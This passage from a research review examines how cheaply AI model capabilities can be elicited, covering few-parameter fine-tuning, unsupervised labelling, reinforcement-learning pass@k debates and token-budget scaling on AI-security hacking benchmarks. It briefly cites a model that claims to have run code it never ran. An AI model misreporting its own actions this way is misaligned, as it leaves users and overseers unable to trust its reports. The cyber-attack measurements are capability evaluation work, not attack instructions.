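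Two features of these exercises make it possible to improve an agent with little labor or compute. A program can immediately check whether the flag is right, so nobody has to read 33 attempts and pick the good one. The agent can also start again from the same position after a failure. Wei and colleagues contrast this with systems that a failed attempt changes, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. There the agent gets one chance, so it has to improve beforehand on practice tasks, which takes more compute and gains less.

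The same distinction applies to ordinary work. A programmer with good automatic tests can let a model try 30 times overnight and keep a version that passes. A company that uses a model to negotiate with a supplier gets one attempt, and may not know for a year whether the contract was good.

### How small a change can be

If elicitation mostly brings out abilities that a model already has, small changes to its weights should often be enough. Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* by training only a small, random subset of a model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the base model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. Even the larger number is a tiny share of a model's billions of parameters. The pattern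 held across different kinds of task, model sizes and model families.

A hundred parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. That is too little space to hold the rules of arithmetic and the skill of reading a word problem, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. Someone who finds a useful change this small can also send it to every other holder of the same model in a short message.

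Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained just 13 parameters (26 bytes) of an open 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and raised its accuracy on GSM8K's maths word problems from 76% to 91%. The gain is under four points if measured from 88.2%, an untrained score for the same model that the paper also lists, taken from another group's tests. Harder problems leave more room for improvement, and training 13 parameters raised the average score across six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems, which would make the models unusually easy to improve.

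The 91% depended on reinforcement learning. When Morris and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate written solutions, it reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. They suggest that imitation makes a model absorb every detail of a solution, including the wording, while a reward indicates only whether the answer was right. That smaller amount of information can fit into a few parameters, but training with this kind of reward requires problems whose answers a program can check.

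Training only a few parameters also doesn't reduce computation proportionally, because each training example still has to run through the whole model, and the computer still has to work out how those parameters affect the result. A holder saves memory and storage, but still needs hardware that can run the full model many thousands of times.

*Bits That Count* (2026), a later study on the same question, measures how much generally useful information a model takes in during training, using a quantity defined in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. It reports that if a model already has an ability, a few bits from a single example can often elicit a large part of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a similar level takes orders of magnitude more information. This is more plausible if the model can already do the task and lacks only information about what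 the user wants, which one example can provide.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found a similar divide for habits rather than skills. They worked with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. They trained 5% of the parameters in a small add-on to the model, using examples of this habit. The model then showed the habit 64% as strongly as when they trained the whole add-on. When they did the same with two behaviours that a large search had never found in the model, angry outbursts at users and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero for both.

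So the second view has good evidence for abilities the model learned during the developer's training, but much less for abilities it never learned.

### Elicitation without human labels

Fine-tuning normally needs examples with correct answers, and paying people to write them can cost far more than the computing. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called internal coherence maximization, which has the model label its own training examples instead.

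An example might be a maths problem with a proposed solution, which the model has to mark as true or false. The method begins with about eight examples and gives them random labels. It then picks another example, asks the model which label fits best with all the others, and repairs any contradictions. It always keeps the new label if the whole set now scores better. Early on it sometimes keeps one that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck. The score is

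U = α · P − I

where P adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each label when it sees all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Two different answers to the same problem can't both be true, for instance, so marking both as true counts as a contradiction. Without I, the model could get a high score by giving every example the same label. Labelling took two to four rounds per example on average.

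A set of labels scores well when all the labels follow one idea that the model already understands, such as whether a calculation is correct. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why this can work so well. In the worst case, unlabelled data cuts the number of labelled examples a learner needs by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be large for something as complex as a language model.

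Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on these labels. The models judged maths solutions with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on the true answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy was 90.9% compared with 92.0%. At choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, models trained on the model's own labels scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for those trained on labels from paid crowd workers. The researchers write that they were very sceptical at first, and one of them reproduced the results with separate code.

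They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human preference labels. On average it matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding, probably because people can label those two subjects very accurately. A poor holder could not have copied this experiment, which took 250,000 rounds of reinforcement learning on a leading model. But the model itself produced the labels, which usually require a paid workforce.

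The method can find only ideas that are prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference and did no better than chance. Many holders want something similarly particular, such as a publisher with an unusual house style, and they would still have to supply examples.

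Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets are tidier than real data. They built new ones in which something other than truth stood out, almost all the examples had the same label, or some questions had no definite answer. None of the methods they tried did reliably well on any of these. For example, when the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

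In these tests, Canavan and colleagues used a simpler method related to that of Wen and colleagues, not the full version. The simpler method labels examples about as accurately and costs much less to run. It appeared within about a year, which shows how quickly a published method can become cheaper, even while its reliability remains in doubt.

Wen and colleagues needed the true answers to tell that their 77.0% was close to the best possible result, so a model holder without labels could not make the same check.

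### Copying and searching

A price like $36 covers only the training run that worked, and finding that run costs more. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates (settings for how far each training step moves the parameters) at every update size and averaged the results over three random starts, which makes 21 training runs per size. In the GSM8K experiments, each run generated four solutions to each of 7,500 problems and went through the set three times, for a total of 90,000 solutions. The search that produced the 26-byte file therefore generated about 1.9 million solutions.

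AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, also shows that elicitation methods are easier to copy than to develop. According to Davidson and colleagues, its developers made six successive additions to a model with one billion parameters, raising the share of problems it solved from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the additions account for the whole rise, and three of the others slightly lowered the score when added. Someone copying the system can use the two that work without developing and testing the other four.

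People who hold the second view can answer that one laboratory pays for the search once and everyone else copies the result. This depends on somebody publishing the result. Epoch AI notes that most leading developers have disclosed relatively little about how they train reasoning models, with DeepSeek as the main exception. If a few such companies stopped publishing, much of the spread would stop too. Davidson and colleagues themselves left open who had found the best methods so far and what resources that had taken. A follower with a different model may also have to repeat part of the search, because the best learning rate changes with the size of the update.

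Most of the cheap successes also involve tasks that a program can check, such as finding a hidden flag, solving a maths problem or writing code that runs. Epoch AI found that reasoning training produced the largest gains on such tasks and almost none on a test of fiction writing. It warns that the reason for this difference is uncertain, since reasoning models also did well on one test of open-ended, creative answers. Wen and colleagues provide the clearest exception to the pattern, though only for judgements that models can already make.

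On tasks that a program can check, a holder with little money is probably not far behind a rich one. Wei and colleagues found that returns diminish quickly with both extra attempts and extra steps, so the first few dollars buy a large part of the available improvement. Where no program can judge the work, a rich holder can pay experts for a thousand hours of labelling that a poor one can't afford. The case that elicitation is cheap and spreads is therefore weakest for work such as legal advice or long-term planning, where good judgement is expensive and a published method doesn't supply it.

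Some published methods may no longer be worth copying. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested hand-designed scaffolds on machine-learning engineering by adding search trees, separate planners and teams of workers to an ordinary coding agent. The additions brought little benefit and often made results worse. The paper suggests this is because developers now train their models to do what the scaffold used to do, such as deciding what to try next, recovering from failed steps and knowing when to stop. Someone who downloads such a model would get most of the benefit immediately.

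## The case that developers have already done most of it

On this third view, post-training is itself elicitation, and the developer does it with more staff, data and computing power than almost any later holder has. If developers now train their models to do what scaffolds used to do, a released model may show most of its ability in ordinary use, leaving little for later holders to elicit, whatever their resources.

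*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, compares post-training to the work Formula 1 teams do during a season, with the base model as the chassis. Teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving everything around them, and the best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. The essay's example is the open model OLMoE Instruct, whose average test score rose from 35 to 48 between its first and second versions, although most of the pre-training stayed the same.

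The essay also argues that a model probably has most of its mathematical skill before reinforcement learning, because the training seems to use too few problems to teach it that much. Developers of open models once fine-tuned on as many as 14 million maths examples, whereas reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gets much better results. The comparison is a little unfair, because in reinforcement learning the model may write dozens of solutions to each problem and learn from all of them.

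### GPT-4 before and after OpenAI's training

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, produced the first strong evidence for this view in March 2024. It had access to both the GPT-4 base model and the released versions, so it could compare what OpenAI's post-training had added with what an outside team could add afterwards. Its 195 tasks included repairing servers, solving programming puzzles and answering questions using a browser.

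| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | Basic | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Basic | 30% (±6) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | METR's best | 38% (±6) |

The basic scaffold offered only a command line and Python. METR's best scaffold added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. With it, the model also proposed eight actions at each step, and a reward model that METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them.

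OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's own work added eight points, a gain that was not statistically significant. If the errors in the last two rows are independent, the true gain could be between about zero and 16 points. The experiment therefore can't rule out that METR added more than half as much as OpenAI did.

METR also tried two popular public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of the ReAct method. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. So a holder who chose a well-known tool in 2023 could easily have lost some of the ability that OpenAI had brought out.

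METR listed reasons why its estimates might be too high. It had chosen tasks partly because its agents could do some of them, which exaggerates the differences between agents. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% figure for that model is probably too low. On the other hand, the tasks may have been close to what OpenAI had already trained for, leaving less room for improvement than on dangerous tasks, for example. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, left many obvious techniques untried, and expected "substantial headroom to remain".

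Two of these problems bias the result towards the third view. The hurried work on the base model makes OpenAI's contribution look larger, and the limited fine-tuning makes METR's look smaller.

The result seems to conflict with the InterCode hacking exercises, where a better scaffold raised GPT-4o's score from 50% to 92%, even though OpenAI had already post-trained that model too. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. InterCode's basic scaffold stopped the model after ten steps, while METR's allowed 500,000 tokens per task. METR's agents had stopped improving by that limit, though in later tests newer models kept scoring higher with larger budgets. Fixing a crude scaffold can help a lot, but there is less to gain once its obvious faults are gone.

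### How much a holder still has to add

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured what remains to be added in a different way. The hypothesis in the title holds that models learn almost everything in pre-training and that later training mostly brings it to the surface. To make this precise, they define a task's complexity, for a given model and target score, as

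C = the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score when it has access to the model's weights

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers looked for short ones and treated their lengths as upper limits on the minimum.

The base version of the open model Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 0.6 megabytes to reach its best score on GSM8K's maths word problems, and the base version of the smaller SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes. For the post-trained versions of both models, making the program longer than about one kilobyte hardly improved the score. The post-trained versions also scored higher, with SmolLM3's best score rising from 58.4% to 82.8%.

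This is close to what the third view predicts, since a kilobyte is a page of instructions at most. But the developers had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, so the result applies to tasks they had prepared for. Finding a short program can also take a lot of computation, which the program's length doesn't reflect.

### Reliable ability or new ability

Describing post-training as elicitation assumes that it mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. Researchers have debated this since 2025, mainly for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If such training only makes existing abilities reliable, the base model limits what the developer and every later holder can achieve with it. A holder who can afford more training may go well beyond the released model if the training creates new abilities.

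The main evidence comes from pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of its attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 99.4% chance of solving B, while the trained model still solves only A. Training has made the model much more reliable but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

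Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The table shows one experiment, in which they trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 problems kept out of training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
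| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Another test used 30 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. The base model solved 23 of them at least once, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. A model can reach a right answer by luck if it has enough attempts, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge.

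They did find a way to expand what a model can solve, which was distillation, or training it on a stronger model's written solutions.

These results support the idea that post-training is elicitation, but they count against the claim that developers have finished eliciting what their models can do. After 450 training steps, the trained model's score with one attempt was still about 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. Six training algorithms left similar gaps. A holder with a program that checks answers can close some of this gap by running the model many times.

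### Replies from longer and harder training

The base model did not catch up in every experiment. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reported that a trained model led its base model by 13 to 30 points at every number of attempts up to 128. Yue and colleagues tested models from the same project and found that the base versions overtook them, so the result seems to depend on the model, the test and the number of attempts.

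Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a clearer exception. They made programming puzzles from a 2010 computer game and wrote them in a new notation, so that no model could have seen the solutions. A small Qwen model failed every test puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because the model never succeeded and so earned no reward.

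Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed. After about 100 steps they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for another 450 steps, then suddenly improved and eventually solved all of them. It's hard to describe this as making an existing ability reliable, although the model might have succeeded once in 10,000 attempts before training. Under Li and Liu's definition, the partial credit that got the model past this barrier is a step towards creating a capability.

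*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues at Harvard, 2026) questioned whether reinforcement learning causes the narrowing at all. The group trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at different stages. If they first fine-tuned the model on written solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32, as in the earlier work, but if they applied it directly to the base model, both rose. They concluded that the fine-tuning had restricted the model.

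But Yue and colleagues had also trained their maths models directly from the base, and the base still caught up. One likely reason for the disagreement is that 32 attempts are too few. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a Qwen base model raised its single-attempt score on 120 AIME problems from 10.3% to 19.8%. The trained model was still almost nine points ahead at 64 attempts, but at 256 it scored 61.4% and the base scored 61.6%. Someone who had stopped at 32 attempts would have concluded that training had expanded what the model could solve.

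Zhang and colleagues then looked at where the single-attempt gain came from. They let the base model write the solution but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, made it perform much worse.

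One well-chosen word gives a holder of the base model about a third of the benefit, but simple rules don't reproduce the rest. The mixture of the two models also solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, more than the trained model did alone. A holder could use that extra variety if the developer published both models, but would have to run both at every step. Zhang and colleagues say their findings don't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new ways of reasoning.

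Tool use may be different, because an agent can find information in one step that it needs for the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the first. Given 64 attempts per question, it solved 81 of 100 questions, compared with 77 before training. The researchers call this a genuine expansion, but the model gained only five questions and lost one. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

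### When training can add something

Differences in the starting models' ability explain some of the conflict between these results. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled that ability by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems of two to ten steps. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, it also improved pass@128 when the training problems had 11 to 14 steps, which the model could solve only occasionally. Training on much harder problems worked less well because the model almost never solved them.

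In November 2026, Qu argued in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning creates ability depends on how often the model already produces a complete solution and on whether it has the separate skills that a solution needs.

Qu taught three small models two operations on a string of digits, such as moving the first digit to the end. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems that combined them. After identical reinforcement learning, two models still solved none, while the third, Gemma, reached 48%. Before this training, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once, which gave it something to learn from. When Qu showed the models 100 worked examples of combined operations before reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning improved all three.

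*Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's ability to combine skills, but only if earlier training had included some combinations. These results come from small models on artificial tasks, so the exact thresholds may not apply to large ones. Still, if a model occasionally does a task, a holder who can check its answers can probably train it to do the task reliably. If the model never does it, the holder probably needs partial credit, worked examples or a stronger model for it to learn from.

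### Whether the untapped reserve has grown

Even if post-training is mostly elicitation, developers may have left a lot of capability in their models unelicited. In a 2025 exchange on the online forum LessWrong, the original poster argued that the amount was large and that people consistently underestimated it. The poster said that companies were putting far more effort into building stronger models than into understanding the ones they had, and that people had discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after its release. The poster, who had studied open models at the company Conjecture, also thought that an hour of learning about prompts and experimenting with them still brought massive returns.

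One commenter thought the reserve of unelicited capability had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because of the kinds of tasks that models now train on with reinforcement learning. Using far more computation on each answer might give people the abilities of models 6 to 12 months ahead, but it would cost too much to be practical.

Another commenter asked for an example of a task that current models failed at but could do with better elicitation. In this commenter's experience, models failed on difficult bugs and unfamiliar code because they weren't intelligent enough, and there was a limit to how much a scaffold could help. The author replied with a list of methods, such as fine-tuning and better prompts, but didn't name a task. The author also argued that being unable to think of examples proved little, because people knew much more about using models than they had three years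 earlier and would presumably learn as much again.

The author eventually said that the reserve had grown in some respects, because companies were advancing quickly, and shrunk in others, because people had found the easy improvements. So the disagreement is partly about which kind of elicitation counts. For scaffolds on ordinary programming tasks, one sceptic cited as evidence a score of 67% for Claude 4 Opus on a software-repair benchmark with only a command line, compared with 74% for a more elaborate setup.

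Recent history supports the author on post-training. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, six months after METR's experiment, and Epoch AI's central estimate is that reasoning training improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. METR had found that a competent outside team could add little to GPT-4 with the methods it tried, but larger gains were still possible, because OpenAI soon found a much better method. One of the sceptics accepted that reasoning models had revealed untapped capability and was unsure how much of it remained.

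The first commenter also conceded that models might still be doing worse than they could on messy, real-world tasks whose results are hard to check. Another participant cited as examples VendingBench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and AI Village, in which agents pursue open-ended goals on ordinary computers. That participant saw far fewer of the errors seen in these two in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which had a better scaffold and more reinforcement learning. Someone else replied that models are worse at operating a computer than at writing code, so extra errors in computer use are weak evidence of poor elicitation.

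The first commenter suggested limiting the uncertainty by assuming that a model could do messy tasks as well as it does the ones it trained on. A critic answered that this assumption gives only a rough limit and can't exclude abilities that nobody has thought to look for. The critic also suspected that elicitation methods would gradually work less well as models advanced, in which case the reserve would grow without anyone noticing.

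### What is left in an open model

How much a holder can add to an open model depends first on how well the developer post-trained it. The first version of OLMoE Instruct evidently left much room for improvement, since its developers soon raised its average score by 13 points. Post-training can also make a model worse. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, fine-tuning on written maths solutions lowered scores on six general tests by four to eight points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. A holder can avoid such losses by starting again from the base model, but only if the developer has released it and the holder can afford the training.

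How much elicitation the developer has already done also depends on how closely the holder's task resembles what the developer trained for. When Zhai and colleagues trained their agent to search, it solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems both before and after. A developer that concentrates on mathematics and programming may similarly leave a model's ability to search a company's private files mostly undeveloped.

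Databricks, a large data-software company, took advantage of this in *KARL* (2026). It used reinforcement learning to improve the open-weight model GLM 4.5 Air at finding and combining information from large document collections. AI agents wrote the training questions, which covered two kinds of search task, and the model also improved on four other kinds. With ten parallel attempts per question, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, the best closed model in the comparison.

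Databricks chose the tests itself, and some of that score comes from the repeated attempts, but the result is still a strong counterexample to the claim that later holders add little. It also shows that when a task lies outside the developer's main interests, improvements are likely to come from holders that, like Databricks, have a research team, a system for producing training questions and the computing power to use them. A small firm with the same model and equally unusual documents would have to use the model as the developer left it, unless a company like Databricks published the improved weights.

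## Whether skill or computing budget is the scarce input

Databricks needed researchers and a training system to improve its open model. But in much of the evidence from 2026, testers got better results just by letting the same model work for longer in the same simple scaffold. If that is enough, a holder needs money for tokens more than it needs specialists, and a holder with only a few important tasks may not need much money either.

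### Longer runs in cybersecurity

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests that the institute ran alongside Irregular, a security company. Each raised the usual limits on some of its private hacking tasks, AISI to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular to 1,000 turns. Both used a form of compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of its record with a summary so that a run can continue past the amount of text the model can process at once.

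Success rates kept rising as token budgets grew. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as too hard.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. One involved a 32-step attack on a company, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau. They write that this required "no specific technical sophistication from the operator", which is the most direct statement in this literature that budget can substitute for skill.

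The choice of model mattered more than the budget, though. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the company attack and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. That is nearly a sixfold improvement, while a tenfold increase in tokens always gave less than a 1.6-fold improvement. A holder still running an old open model would probably gain more from downloading a newer one than from paying for longer runs.

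Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, also found that a larger token budget improved performance, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The firm tested models on 291 offensive-security tasks and timed ten professionals for comparison. GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million.

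AISI's own estimates, in *More compute, more capability*, use a stricter 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. In both studies, each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by between 50% and 70%. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours. But the similar results on two sets of tasks make it unlikely that the effect comes from a quirk of AISI's tests.

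### The log-linear rule

AISI found that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points:

success with T tokens = success with T₀ tokens + g × log₂(T / T₀)

where g is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes 4.64 doublings, so g is 25 / 4.64, or about 5.4 points.

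At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, as many as the run has used so far. Gaining 25 points instead of 5.4 would bring the total to 1.25 billion. A holder that can use ten times as many tokens as a rival leads by about 18 points, whether the two budgets are 1 million and 10 million or 10 million and 100 million. This pattern must eventually break down because no success rate can exceed 100%, but in the middle of the range, a rich holder needs a much larger budget than its rival to gain a modest lead.

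The pattern probably arises because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI examined the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. When a task would take a skilled person twice as long, it needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, though this varied a lot between tasks. If a test contains tasks of many different lengths, each increase in the token budget therefore allows a model to complete more of them.

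AISI's 80% horizon grew only about sevenfold with a budget 20 times larger, whereas it should have grown at least 20-fold if tokens were the only constraint. Unreliability probably explains part of the shortfall, since a long task gives a model more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar pattern in maths puzzles that people solve by writing programs. For most of the models, the tokens spent per correct answer grew more slowly than the time the fastest human solvers took. The chance of getting an answer at all fell exponentially with that time, so unreliability held the models back more than the length of successful runs did.

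### Where extra tokens help

Hacking tasks might be unusually suited to long runs. At AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested this with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They used the same plain scaffold throughout, with large token budgets and compaction. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The table shows what the models gained beyond the upper end of the budgets usual in published tests.

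| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
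| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are averages over models that differed a lot. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems, so 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems.

The small gains on software are consistent with AISI's report that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%, because the starting budgets differ. Stopping a software agent at 1 million tokens substantially lowers its performance, but many published tests already allow several times that, and raising the budget further adds little. A holder with a moderate budget can therefore get most of what these models can do on such tasks in this scaffold.

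The plateau is clearest on HealthBench, where all six models stopped improving noticeably within 16,000 tokens, even though they could have used 600 times as many. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the full budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of questions with a good answer rose from 50% to 78%. The models could often give better medical advice than they did in one attempt, but a holder would need someone who could pick out the best answer, such as a doctor.

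AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running its code or trying out an attack. The results from Humanity's Last Exam support this. Further submissions added 25.2 points when the testers told a model whether each answer was right, but 9.3 points when they only acknowledged each answer. The 9.3 figure includes right answers that the model may later have replaced with wrong ones. A holder who uses a model for real research usually has no answer key from which to give it this feedback.

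Results on defensive security also fit, though less clearly. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated how completed runs would have scored under lower spending limits. Larger budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but brought no meaningful improvement on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive work, where some expensive runs scored below a cheaper one by Claude Opus 4.8. One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that an attacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, while a defender may not.

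### Newer and larger models gain more

Older models often gained little from a large computing budget because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long runs. According to AISI, this began to change with models released around November 2025, which could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed.

McFadyen and colleagues separated three ways in which newer models might do better: solving harder tasks, solving the same tasks more reliably, and using fewer tokens per task. The first two explained most of the progress. Newer models used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks in this part of the study, but the reductions were uneven.

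A larger computing budget tends to help more when the holder has a better model. On the hacking tasks, newer models gained much more than older ones from each tenfold increase in tokens. But on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, a model's age made little difference to how quickly its score rose as tokens increased.

A task stops needing a large computing budget once models become good enough at it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* kept its limit at 2.5 million tokens so that models could be compared over time. Within that limit, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. A larger budget would not improve those results, so a well-resourced holder's advantage now lies in harder tasks.

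Holders that can afford to run only small models are at a further disadvantage. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which came out on the same day. OpenAI used nine times as much computation to train the larger one. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. The smaller model gained more on some easier tests, but the larger one scored higher at every budget.

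Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period. This doesn't contradict AISI's hacking results, because most of the tests in Ruiloba Portilla's analysis consist of questions with short answers, which soon leave a model with nothing useful to do with more tokens. The analysis also compares published scores for many different models, so differences other than training computation and tokens may have affected the result.

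### What a long run costs

A single long run is cheap for a company or research group. AISI limited each run to 50 million tokens and paid about $10 per run on average, and never more than $60. Irregular paid from under $1 for easy tasks to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

The cost becomes substantial when a holder wants to compare many setups. For example, AISI's full set of narrow hacking tasks has 96, so five attempts at each would take 480 runs and cost about $4,800 at $10 a run. Trying 20 configurations, such as five prompts in each of four scaffolds, would bring the total to about $96,000. This is in the same range as the rental cost of AgentFlow's week on 192 GPUs, and thousands of times the price of the 8-GPU-hour experiment.

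Open models can reduce that bill a lot. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives these prices for a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network:

| Model | Weights | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Closed | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 |

The open-model prices are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices. AISI used other providers, so its actual costs may have differed, and a holder that runs its own machines would pay for those instead. But if the DeepSeek price applies to the narrow tasks, a full 50-million-token run costs about 60 cents, and the 20-configuration comparison would cost no more than about $5,700.

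The cheapest model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was also the weakest of these. On the company network, it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not among the leaders in hacking ability. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of a 32-step attack and then stalled. Low token prices don't help once a model stalls like this.

On tasks that both models always solved, however, the open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A holder with routine work doesn't need the better model and can afford to do far more of that work with the open one.

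AISI did no special elicitation on the open models and says its setup therefore probably underestimates their best performance "slightly". AISI did not measure this shortfall, but it has a lot of experience with elicitation, and its judgement suggests that it expected its own specialists to add little to what a plain scaffold and a large budget had already achieved.

### People with chatbots and an agent without experts

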